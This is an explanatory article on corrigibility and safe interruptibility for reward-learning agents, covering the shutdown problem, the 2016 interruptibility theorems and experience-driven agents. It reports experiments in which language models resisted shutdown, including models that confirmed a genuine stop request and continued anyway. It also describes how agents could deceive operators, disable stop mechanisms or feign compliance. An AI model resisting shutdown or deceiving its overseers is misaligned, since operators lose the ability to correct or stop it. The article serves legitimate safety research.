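# Corrigibility and Safe Interruptibility for Agents That Learn Continually from Reward

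## Reward-learning agents and the shutdown problem

An artificial agent is corrigible if it accepts shutdown and changes to its goal, does not deceive its operator, and keeps the means of correction working. The operator is the person entitled to stop, override or correct the agent. Safe interruptibility is a narrower property. A learning agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during learning do not change the behavior it ends up with. An interruption temporarily replaces the agent's chosen actions with others, such as halting.

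Between 2010 and 2017, researchers studied corrigibility and safe interruptibility in reward-maximizing agents, which learn or plan to maximize the expected sum of a numerical reward over time. They proved theorems about simple mathematical agents, and interest then moved to language models, which learn mostly from human text. New companies now want to build experience-driven agents, which learn mainly from the results of their own actions and keep learning after deployment. The earlier theorems apply better to these agents than to chatbots, provided the theorems' assumptions hold.

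### A small example

The usual setting for the theorems is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a cart carries parcels from a loading bay to a shelf. From the bay it can enter a corridor or go round by the yard. In the corridor it can deliver the parcel or halt, and either action ends the trip. The yard route also ends in a delivery, but takes three moves instead of two. A delivery by either route earns a reward of 10, and everything else, including halting, earns 0.

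A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Enter the corridor, then deliver" is a policy for the cart. Most models also include a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward is multiplied by γ once for every move the agent waits for it. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes that action and follows a stated policy afterwards.

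If γ is 0.9 and the agent always delivers, entering the corridor has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and entering the yard has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, so the corridor is the better choice. But a Q-value depends on what the agent does next. If the agent halted in the corridor on half of all trips, entering it would be worth only 4.5, and the yard would be the better choice.

An agent that does not know these numbers can estimate them by trial and error. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then changes the estimate like this:

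Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

In words, the old estimate moves a fraction α, the learning rate, toward a target. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state; "max" picks out the highest estimate over all actions a′. Sarsa, which takes its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, has almost the same rule:

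Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes in the next state, good or bad.

A single trip shows how Q-learning and Sarsa differ. Suppose the cart's estimates are already correct, α is 0.2, and the cart enters the corridor and then halts while exploring. Under Q-learning, the target for entering the corridor is still 9, because delivering was available and was the best action, so the estimate doesn't change. Under Sarsa, the target is 0 because the cart halted, and the estimate falls from 9 to 7.2. The yard, at 8.1, now has the higher estimate. Sarsa is an on-policy method because it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its mistakes. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns the value of the best policy while the agent follows another.

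### Why a reward maximizer may avoid being stopped

If an agent expects a reward of 10 from continuing and 0 from stopping, it does better by avoiding the stop in any way that reduces its reward by less than 10. This incentive comes only from the difference in expected reward, so it doesn't require a fear of death or a built-in wish to survive. If the agent instead expects less reward from continuing than from stopping, it has an incentive to cause the stop.

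Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued more generally that staying in operation helps with a wide range of goals, so agents with very different goals can be expected to seek it. This pattern is known as instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people prefer, and that showing survival serves one goal does not show that it serves the whole set. Thorstad also objects that the argument does not establish that agents would resist shutdown when their actions were leading to an existential catastrophe, since a catastrophe would defeat many goals too.

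The objection is weaker for a reward maximizer than for agents in general. The designers have already combined everything the agent is supposed to care about into one number, so all that matters is whether that number is higher if the agent keeps running. Designers could make it lower by giving the agent a penalty of more than 10 for avoiding a stop. But this works only for the kinds of avoidance they think to penalize, and a capable agent would still gain by finding one they had missed.

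An agent can come to avoid interruption in two ways. One is by learning from past interruptions. Suppose an operator in the corridor halts the cart on some of its trips. If the cart learns by Sarsa, and the halts count as its own actions, the corridor's value falls in proportion to the share of trips halted. Once that share exceeds one in ten, the value drops below 8.1 and the cart takes the yard instead. It does so because the corridor has yielded less reward, without any concept of an operator or plan to escape one. This kind of avoidance requires at least one interruption after which the agent keeps learning, so the agent cannot learn it from a final shutdown.

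An agent can also come to resist shutdown through planning. If it has a model of the world, it can predict that a person is about to press a button, that its reward will then stop, and that locking the door would prevent this. It can act on this prediction even if it has never been interrupted, and it can resist a permanent shutdown as readily as a brief one. A learning rule that keeps past interruptions from affecting the Q-values does not stop a planner from predicting the next one.

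### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what an agent without these incentives would have to be like. They counted an agent as corrigible if it meets at least four requirements:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
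- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) uses shutdown, the crudest form of correction, as a test case. The shutdown problem is to design a capable agent that stops when told to and doesn't try to prevent or cause the shutdown command. In the paper's version, any agents it builds must also obey shutdown commands, and it must otherwise pursue its normal goal.

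One model of the shutdown problem has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent receives its ordinary utility, which serves as its reward. If they do, the agent receives a fixed amount of utility for shutting down and less for anything else, so it shuts down. This makes the agent obey once the button is pressed, but the size of the fixed amount determines how it behaves before then.

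Suppose that an agent gets a reward of 10 if it is not shut down, and that the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability one half. The agent can deceive them, which cuts that probability to one tenth but lowers its reward for continuing to 9. If shutdown gives no reward, honesty has an expected value of 5, while deception has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Deception has the higher expected value until the shutdown reward reaches 7.75. Soares and colleagues proved that for any action that lowers the agent's reward but makes a press less likely, there is a shutdown reward below which the agent prefers that action. They also proved that if the shutdown reward is too large, the agent prefers to get the button pressed.

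If an agent expects a reward of 10 from continuing, giving it exactly 10 when it is stopped removes its incentives both to resist shutdown and to seek it. Utility indifference applies this idea by giving a stopped agent the reward it expected from continuing. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their conditions and called the problem "wide-open".

Thorstad leaves out the ban on an agent causing its own shutdown, arguing that it might be good for an agent about to do great harm to invite it. The argument for keeping the ban is that an agent that benefits from shutdown but cannot reach the button could deliberately do damage until somebody presses it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's 2024 statement of the problem keeps the ban. Thornley also proved, under six assumptions, that an agent that prefers either being shut down or staying on will try to bring about the outcome it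 prefers.

### Tests on language models

Recent experiments on shutdown have mostly used language models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would run a script that shut them down. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown, meaning they went on to answer further questions, between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt telling the models to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Stronger wording that put shutdown above every other instruction cut Grok 4's rate to 2%.

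For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt an early version of this experiment from the same year. Under the original instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the shutdown command in only 7% of 1,000 runs. A warning that it must comply raised this to 84%. Compliance reached 100% when the team stated that shutdown took precedence over everything else and explained which command to use, and it stayed there when the team added that a newer model would replace the current one. The same wording ended the resistance in o3 and o4-mini. The team concluded that the models had been unsure which of two instructions to follow. It did not claim that its wording would work everywhere, and it noted that Gemini often suspected a trick.

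One critic replied beneath the post that accepting this explanation means conceding the main point. The models had identified shutdown as an obstacle to the task, which is all that instrumental convergence predicts, and had merely given more weight to an explicit instruction. The critic expected such reasoning to grow stronger with more reward-based training on long tasks. The experiment cannot settle that, but it does show how much of the good result depended on the models' disposition to follow instructions. A pure reward learner has no such disposition unless obedience affects its reward.

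*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., October 2026) tested a much wider range of situations. It took recordings of agents working on software and command-line tasks, cut each recording at some point, inserted a request to stop, and gave the model a tool for checking the operator's signature. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the rate of non-compliance was 0.8%, 1.4% or 3.6%, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for a single model on one set of tasks was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models checked the signature, found it genuine and carried on anyway, often citing unfinished work. When told to stop because its budget was nearly spent, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

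Most of the figures were worse without the signature tool. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's rate rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23.0%. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the models had to read, where the right response was to continue. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, and Fable 5 stopped for one. Part of what looks like resistance is therefore doubt about who is asking. The mathematical models leave out this difficulty because they assume that every press of the button is genuine.

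All these tests measure how a model with fixed parameters responds to a single request. They give no evidence on whether a history of interruptions would change what an agent learns, which is the question behind safe interruptibility.

### Why reward learners are back in view

That question is relevant again because researchers are again proposing the kind of agent it was about. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that human data is running out as a source of progress and that agents will have to generate their own. Silver led the research on AlphaGo, a DeepMind system that defeated the human champion at the board game Go, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward. The agent they describe has a single stream of experience that lasts for years, and it acts on the world directly through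 computers, sensors or laboratory equipment. Its rewards come from measured consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results, whereas today's language models are often trained on a person's judgment of an answer. It may also plan with a world model that predicts the effects of its actions, including the reward, and it corrects that model as it learns.

An agent that learns continually from reward and plans ahead could come to avoid interruption, either by learning from past interruptions or by anticipating future ones. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that long autonomous operation gives "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene and mediate the agent's actions". They answer in part that user feedback could adjust the reward over time. They also count it as a safety benefit that an agent could learn to work around malfunctioning hardware. But a switch that keeps halting the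 agent affects its reward much as a malfunction would, so the designers would have to make the agent treat the two differently.

Silver has since founded a company in London, Ineffable Intelligence, to build an agent of this general kind. It raised $1.1 billion in a seed round led by Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners, which valued it at $5.1 billion after the investment (Cooley, *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing*, 2026). The British state has also invested through its fund Sovereign AI, which is giving the company access to public supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). In a joint announcement with Google Cloud (2026), Ineffable described its aim as a "superlearner" that endlessly discovers knowledge and skills without relying on human data. As of June, the company had no product (Stanciuc, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google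 Cloud*, 2026).

Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to start Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. The lab's goal is an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to Constantin (2026), *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by their investor Sequoia Capital, the two describe what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need constant updating. Nichols (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* that Radical Ventures and Amplify have also invested.

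None of this means that the field is about to abandon language models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report on possible routes to superintelligence, calls true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict, but it treats continual learning as something researchers are already trying to add to current models. Some of the conditions in the old theorems could therefore come to apply to language models too, without a paradigm shift.

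An agent trained by reward need not have reward as its goal. Training uses reward to make some behavior more likely and other behavior less likely, and several different goals could produce the same rewarded behavior. A cart that earns reward for deliveries might have learned to head for the lamp above the shelf, and nobody would notice until someone moved the lamp. In the small Q-learning example, the agent does aim at reward, because it picks whichever action has the highest estimate. That a large neural network also aims at reward is a hypothesis. Continued learning makes it more plausible, since a cart that follows the lamp to the wrong place stops earning reward and its behavior changes. But learning cannot undo an irreversible action, and disabling a shutdown mechanism could be one.

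### Four questions

Four questions help to decide whether a theorem or a proposed safeguard applies to an experience-driven agent.

Soares and colleagues analyze an agent that maximizes a utility function programmers write down in advance. Silver and Sutton's agent would maximize a reward computed from measurements, and the way those measurements are combined could change over time. A proof about one agent does not automatically apply to the other, and neither kind of proof covers a trained network that pursues some other goal.

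The same interruption can affect the same learning algorithm differently, depending on whether it is recorded as the agent's own action or as part of the environment. Suppose the operator halts the cart in the corridor on half of its trips. If the cart's records show that it chose to halt and earned 0, Q-learning still values the corridor at 9. If they show that it chose to deliver and earned 0, the value of delivering falls to 5 and the value of the corridor falls to 4.5, so Q-learning takes the yard, as Sarsa does.

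To set a payment that removes the incentive to deceive, the operator must know the value of carrying on. The payment of 10 was easy to set because the example supplied that value. An operator who guessed 7 would have got a deceptive agent. Soares and colleagues also assume that programmers can specify what a safe shutdown is, which they call unrealistic. This kind of knowledge will be harder to get if the agent is meant to go beyond what people know.

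Many guarantees about learning concern the limit, in which the agent has tried every action in every state over and over in an environment whose rules don't change. If Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis is right, the agent will never reach that limit, and the operator will need assurances about how it behaves while it is still learning.

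## Safely interruptible agents: the 2016 theorems

A warehouse robot can stay inside and sort boxes, or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so the designers set a reward of 1 for carrying a box and 0.6 for sorting one. But it rains half the time, and the operator then has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so the robot earns 0 for that trip. The robot learns to expect less reward for going outside than the designers intended, which gives it more reason to stay in and sort.

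Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute used this example to introduce safe interruptibility in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They argued that the robot goes wrong because it treats the operator's interventions as part of its task. They wanted it to learn as if it would never be interrupted again.

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a counterexample in which deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's data leaves the agent biased. Suppose an agent can choose action b, worth 1/2, or action a, which is worth 1/3 on average and has a good outcome worth 2/3 and a bad one. The operator interrupts whenever the bad outcome occurs. If the designers delete the interrupted runs, only the good outcomes of action a remain in the data. Action a then seems to be worth 2/3, so the agent chooses it over b, earning less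 than before and provoking more interruptions.

### The interruption scheme

Orseau and Armstrong left the data alone and changed the way an interruption works. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I looks at the history so far and gives a number from 0 to 1 for whether an interruption should start. It might give 1 when the operator sends a digitally signed signal or when a sensor detects the edge of a cliff, and 0 otherwise.
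- The number θ is the probability that the agent complies once I equals 1. It can change over time.
- The interruption policy supplies the agent's actions during the interruption. It might stop all motion, or make the robot step back from the cliff.

The policy that the agent has learned for itself is its base policy. At every step, the agent's actual behavior is a mixture of the two policies:

probability of action a = θ × I × (its probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (its probability under the base policy)

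If the operator presses the button while θ is 0.9, the agent obeys with probability 0.9 and otherwise ignores it. The agent makes a new independent draw at every step, so the chance that it ignores the button twice in a row is 1%. How often the operator presses the button does not depend on θ.

The interruption scheme is part of the agent rather than the environment, because it changes which action the agent takes but not the consequences of each action. In the record, an interruption looks as if the agent decided to halt. Halting in the corridor leads to the same next state and the same reward whichever policy selected that action. An agent that learns the consequences of actions therefore learns the same thing with or without interruptions.

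Although the scheme is part of the agent in this mathematical sense, the base policy has no control over it. Engineers could build it as a separate layer that replaces the base policy's commands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to put override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. But its definition of interruptibility also requires that the agent cannot tamper with them. Orseau and Armstrong assume this, since no action in their model can alter I or θ.

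While the paper was under review, Armstrong's *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* (2016) described corrigibility as safe change of values and interruptibility as safe change of policy. This sense of corrigibility is narrower than the one Soares and colleagues had proposed, but it makes clear that an operator who interrupts an agent temporarily changes what the agent does, not what it earns reward for.

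### The definition of safe interruptibility

The definition of safe interruptibility compares two futures for an agent that has been learning under an interruption scheme. Both start from the agent's current situation and have no further interruptions, but in one the agent follows its base policy and in the other it follows the best possible policy for that world. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a schedule for θ that rises to 1 under which the difference in value between these futures shrinks to zero as learning goes on.

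The strong version of the definition requires the difference to go to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires only that the average of all the differences so far goes to zero, so the agent may keep having lapses as long as they become rare.

The standard of comparison is the best policy for an agent that nobody will interrupt again. A safely interruptible warehouse robot therefore keeps going outside, and the operator has to fetch it every time it rains. The purpose of the definition is that the robot learns nothing from being fetched. θ must also rise to 1, because otherwise an agent could meet the definition by always ignoring the button.

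Both futures start from the agent's current situation, so the definition doesn't penalize the agent for getting there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, by this kind of standard, an agent in a trap acts optimally because the best policy would do no better from inside the trap. An agent that has wrecked the warehouse could meet the definition for the same reason. "Safe" here refers only to the effect of interruptions on learning.

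### Why an agent that counts interruptions avoids them

Orseau and Armstrong used a two-state world with a discount factor of 0.5 to show how an agent can fail the test. In state 1, action b earns 0.9 and the agent stays there, while action a earns 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action a also earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take action b, which earns 0.

With no interruptions, always choosing a earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Staying in state 1 and choosing b is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The best uninterrupted policy is therefore to choose a.

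Now suppose the operator always presses the button in state 2 and θ is 0.5. An agent that chooses a earns 1 on the first step. On the second step it earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, which is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after discounting. Later interruptions reduce the value of the remaining rewards to less than 0.5. Choosing a is therefore worth less than 1.75, while staying in state 1 is still worth 1.8.

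An agent that maximizes reward under continuing interruptions will therefore choose b and never enter state 2. By the same calculation, the value of choosing a is below 2 − θ/2, so avoiding state 2 yields more reward whenever θ is at least 0.4. Since θ has to rise to 1, it will eventually pass 0.4. The agent then gets 0.2 less reward per step than the best uninterrupted policy, so it fails even the weak version. An operator who looked only at the log of interruptions might not notice anything wrong, because an agent that stays in state 1 never disobeys the button.

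The best uninterrupted policy passes the test trivially, because the test compares it with itself. Designers could therefore train an agent without interruptions, freeze its policy and then add the interruption scheme. Orseau and Armstrong thought the real difficulty was with an agent that is "constantly learning and adapting to a changing environment". This describes an experience-driven agent well, but their proofs assume a world whose rules stay the same.

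### Q-learning, Sarsa and a small repair

Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. The proof shows that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions, so a standard theorem guarantees that its Q-values converge to those of the best policy. That theorem applies whichever policy chose the actions, because Q-learning is off-policy. As random exploration fades, the base policy comes to always pick the action with the highest Q-value, which by then is the best action.

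Interruptions can still change how often the agent visits each state, and so how fast it learns about that state, but not what it eventually learns there. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) calls such a learning rule neutral, meaning that, given the state and the action, neither the agent's experience nor its update depends on θ. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* observes that, in terms of utility indifference, an off-policy learner needs no compensatory reward for an interruption.

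Sarsa fails even the weak version. It is on-policy, so its Q-values converge to the value of interrupted behavior. When I equals 1, the value of the next state becomes θ times the value of the imposed action plus (1 − θ) times the value of the best action. In the two-state world, this makes b look better than a, so a Sarsa agent learns to stay in state 1.

Orseau and Armstrong repaired Sarsa with one change to its update rule. In their version, Safe Sarsa, the next action a′ used in the target always comes from the base policy, even when the interruption policy is choosing the agent's actual action. Suppose the operator halts the parcel cart in the corridor, and the cart explores on a tenth of its steps by choosing at random between delivering and halting. Safe Sarsa then draws "halt" as a′ 5% of the time, so the average target for entering the corridor is 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, whereas ordinary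 Sarsa's target is 0. Safe Sarsa's target still reflects the cart's own random halts but not the operator's interruptions. As exploration fades, the average target rises to 9.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning algorithm has an easy repair of this kind, giving policy search as an example. A policy-search method adjusts the agent's policy directly, so it may have no separate estimate of an action's value to protect from the interruptions.

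### The conditions

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa need five conditions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time.
- Rewards stay between fixed limits.
- For each action in each state, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n at the nth update satisfies this. The rates shrink fast enough for chance variations to average out, but slowly enough to correct any initial error.
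- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, while the share of random actions in its base policy shrinks to zero.
- θ rises to 1.

The requirements on exploration and on θ are in tension. Suppose the operator presses the button every time the cart enters the corridor, and the interruption policy always halts the cart. If θ were exactly 1, the cart would never deliver from the corridor, and it could not learn the value of delivering there unless it sometimes ignored the button.

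Orseau and Armstrong proved that a schedule based on visits is slow enough. On its nth visit to a state, the agent explores with probability c/√n and ignores the button with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The probability of doing both is then proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never stops trying each action. If it ignored the button with probability 1/n instead, the probability of doing both would be proportional to 1/n^1.5, which has a finite sum, and the agent could eventually stop trying some actions.

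With c′ equal to 1, the agent obeys 90% of presses in a state after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. Orseau and Armstrong also give a much slower schedule that depends only on the time t, with θ = 1 − c′/log t. With the same c′, the agent still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps and takes more than 10^43 steps to reach 99% compliance. With a smaller c′, the agent is more obedient from the start but learns more slowly about the states where the operator interrupts.

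El Mhamdi and colleagues note that these schedules guard against the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that a faster schedule may be enough in practice. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee. An operator who needs an emergency stop that works on the first press cannot rely on the scheme alone. A second switch that always works would solve that problem, but wherever the operator always used it, the agent would stop exploring and the theorems would no longer apply.

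### An agent for every deterministic computable world

The assumption that the world is finite and the agent can recover from every mistake is strong, so Orseau and Armstrong also proved a result for a much larger class of worlds. It covers every deterministic world that a computer program could simulate, no matter how complicated its history is, including worlds where the agent can make mistakes it can never recover from.

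The best-known ideal agent for such worlds is AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI assigns a prior probability to every computable world, updates these probabilities on what it observes, and plans for the greatest expected reward. But it may stop exploring too early and never find the best policy, so Orseau and Armstrong started instead from an agent that Tor Lattimore and Hutter described in 2011. That agent has a numbered list of all the possible worlds. It finds the first one that fits everything it has observed and follows the best policy for that world. From time to time it takes a burst of random actions instead, and these bursts slowly get longer.

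In the original design, the probability of starting a burst at time t is 1/t. To leave enough bursts uninterrupted, θ could be no higher than about 1 − 1/log(log t), which is only 62% after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong called this "unsatisfyingly slow". They raised the probability of a burst to roughly 1/(2√t), which allows θ to be 1 − 1/log(t + 1), or 93% after a million steps. The drawback is that the agent has about 1,000 bursts of random action in those million steps, instead of about 14. They also made the agent stick to one policy between bursts, which simplified the proof.

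In the proof, the agent only moves down its list of worlds, and it can never pass the true world because no observation will contradict that world. It must therefore settle on some world after a finite time. Suppose it settled on a wrong world whose best policy kept earning noticeably less than the truly best policy. Some fixed number of steps would then expose the error if the agent took the right actions. Uninterrupted bursts of at least that length keep occurring, and in infinitely many of them the agent takes the right actions by chance. It would therefore have rejected the wrong world, which is a contradiction.

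It remains to show that exploration doesn't lower the agent's average value too much. The bursts take up a shrinking share of the agent's time, so their effect on the average goes to zero. But they never stop altogether, and during each burst the agent acts randomly and its value drops, so the theorem gives only the weak version. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) later described an agent called Inq that learns to act optimally in the strong sense in all computable worlds, as long as it looks only a limited distance ahead. The 2016 proof doesn't cover Inq.

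Nobody can build the 2016 agent, since no computer could work through its list. But it still shows in principle that learning to act well in a very wide range of worlds doesn't by itself lead an agent to avoid interruption.

### Applying the theorems to an experience-driven agent

Like the agents in these theorems, an experience-driven agent maximizes a reward it receives from its environment. But Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has designed a correct reward function for the task. If the reward function is correct, interruptions contain no information about the task, and an agent loses nothing by ignoring them.

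Robotics researchers often start from the opposite assumption. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) treats the true reward as unknown and the interventions as evidence about it. In the simplest method of this kind, the agent is deliberately trained to avoid interventions, receiving −1 for each one and 0 otherwise. In one simulation, a supervisor stopped a lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to keep away from the ground altogether, which was the same mistake the warehouse robot made. Pronovost and colleagues corrected this by also rewarding the agent for staying close to an earlier policy that already contained some information about the task.

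Silver and Sutton's agent falls between these cases, since user feedback can adjust its reward. An interruption may be a sign that the reward is wrong, and an agent that ignores it will go on doing what the operator had to stop. A designer could use the interruption to correct the reward function while keeping the interruption out of the Q-values. The 2016 theorems wouldn't cover the resulting agent, because they assume a fixed reward function.

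The theorems also require the agent to record the action an interruption imposes as its own. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, found that this matters in practice. In their small grid, the direct route to the goal passes through a cell that, half of the time, holds the agent until the episode ends. The agent can take a longer route to step on a button that turns this interruption off. After a million training steps, the on-policy algorithm A2C had learned to use the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions. But Leike and colleagues first had to change Rainbow's code so that it recorded "up" when the interruption replaced a move left with a move up. Had it recorded "left", it would have learned that moving left from that cell often leaves it where it is.

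An operator can meet this requirement for an agent that acts through a computer by replacing a command with "wait" and recording the replacement. Cutting the power or revoking a password doesn't meet it, because the agent's commands stay the same while their effects change. The warehouse robot doesn't quite fit either, because when the operator carries it indoors, it moves without having taken any action that would move it. To satisfy the theorem, it would have to drive itself indoors under the interruption policy.

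For each agent, interruptions of other agents are part of the environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam no longer dares to brake. Using a safely interruptible algorithm in each car would not prevent Bob's car from learning this.

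The scheme's main advantage over utility indifference is that the operator needs to know little to use it. Nobody has to estimate how much reward the agent expected. But the operator needs an interruption policy that is safe in every state where it might take over. Halting is safe for the parcel cart, but it may not be for an agent that is partway through running a chemical reaction.

An interruption can also impair the agent after it regains control. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone flying through traffic under the control of a neural network that keeps a running memory of its observations. Temporary overrides disturbed this memory, and the drone collided more often afterwards. The best of three redesigned networks that took account of the interruption cut these collisions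 by 74% without making ordinary flying worse. An agent that keeps learning, however, could use the same information about interruptions to learn to avoid them, so its designers would have to keep that information out of its value estimates.

Finally, every guarantee here applies only in the limit, which an agent would never reach if Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis is right. None of the theorems bounds how far the agent's policy may be from the best one after a year. Exploring enough to reach the limit would also be a problem, because an agent that tries everything will try whatever disables its button. It can at least undo this in a finite world where every state is reachable. Cohen and colleagues proved a related result for worlds with traps. If an agent is certain to become optimal in the strong sense in every computable world, then any given event, including the agent's own destruction,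 will either happen or become permanently out of reach. The proof assumes that the agent cannot get nearly maximal reward forever.

### Planning and the button

Orseau and Armstrong offered their agent for all deterministic computable worlds as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. The agent plans ahead but never expects an interruption, so it doesn't try to prevent one. Each world it considers specifies what the agent will observe after a given action, but not which action the agent will take. So when the agent evaluates a plan, it assumes that it will carry the plan out, however often the operator has overridden it before.

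In the 2017 wiki entry *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky objects that the approach doesn't help with an agent that foresees an interruption before it has had one. He adds that an agent advanced enough to know about the interruption code would have no reason to want it preserved.

The 2016 agent is a partial answer to this objection. An agent with foresight resists interruption only if it also foresees that something will replace its own actions. The 2016 agent fails to foresee this only because the formal model places its program outside the world. Leike and colleagues note that a real agent's program runs on a computer that is part of the world. Whether an experience-driven agent that plans will foresee the replacement depends largely on the design of its world model. If the model predicts what follows from each possible action, the agent may still fail to foresee it. If the model predicts how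 a whole day will go, including what the agent itself will do, it can learn that a pressed button means less reward.

The blind spot can cause trouble even if it lasts. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, consider an agent that reasons as though its shutdown button did nothing. It might learn that the operators expect the button to work and would scrap any agent that didn't respond, so it could decide to "play dead" when they press it. Since playing dead would reduce its reward, it might also try to persuade people or gain power so that it no longer had to.

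Ebtekar and Cohen propose an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward falls too low. They warn that even this agent might build a successor without the safeguard. Safe interruptibility doesn't protect against that either. It also gives the agent no reason to keep its stop button working, which is one of Soares and colleagues' requirements for corrigibility. Suppose the cart's stop signal travels through a cable in the corridor that breaks if the cart drives over it. A safely interruptible cart values the corridor at 9 and the yard at 8.1, so it takes the corridor and breaks the cable. The operator can then no longer stop the cart, even though it wasn't trying to escape. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Armstrong was also affiliated, accordingly described interruptibility as an attempt to formalize one piece of corrigibility.

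### Interruptions announced in advance

Orseau and Armstrong left scheduled interruptions for future work. An operator might interrupt the agent for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, or tell it in advance when an interruption will come and how long it will last. The agent should not resist, but it should prepare so that the interruption does as little damage as possible to its current tasks. They thought that this "may require a completely different solution".

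The definition in "Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the wrong result for scheduled interruptions. It allows any initiation function, including a clock that starts an interruption at 2 a.m. A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if the interruption won't come, so it doesn't prepare for it.

For example, suppose that at 1:30 a laboratory agent can start a one-hour experiment or tidy up. The experiment earns a reward of 10 if it finishes and −5 if it is interrupted, while tidying up earns 1. An agent that ignores the coming interruption compares 10 with 1, starts the experiment and loses 5. An agent that takes the interruption into account compares −5 with 1 and tidies up, as the operator would like. But predicting the interruption also gives the agent a reason to disable the clock if it can. If the penalty for doing so were 2, it could finish the experiment for a net reward of 8.

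Within the 2016 scheme, designers could get around this by starting the interruption early and having the interruption policy do the preparation. At 1:30 the policy could take over, store the samples and then halt. The designers would have to write this procedure for every kind of task, which they could not do for tasks the agent had discovered on its own. An agent meant to run for years will need regular maintenance, so most of its interruptions may well be of this kind.

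## Which learning algorithms ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning ignores interruptions and that ordinary Sarsa does not. An experience-driven agent would probably use neither in its textbook form, so its designers need to know which feature of an algorithm determines whether it ignores interruptions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, traced the difference to the equation that an algorithm's estimates satisfy once learning is complete, which includes the effect of interruptions for some algorithms but not for others.

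### The modified-action MDP

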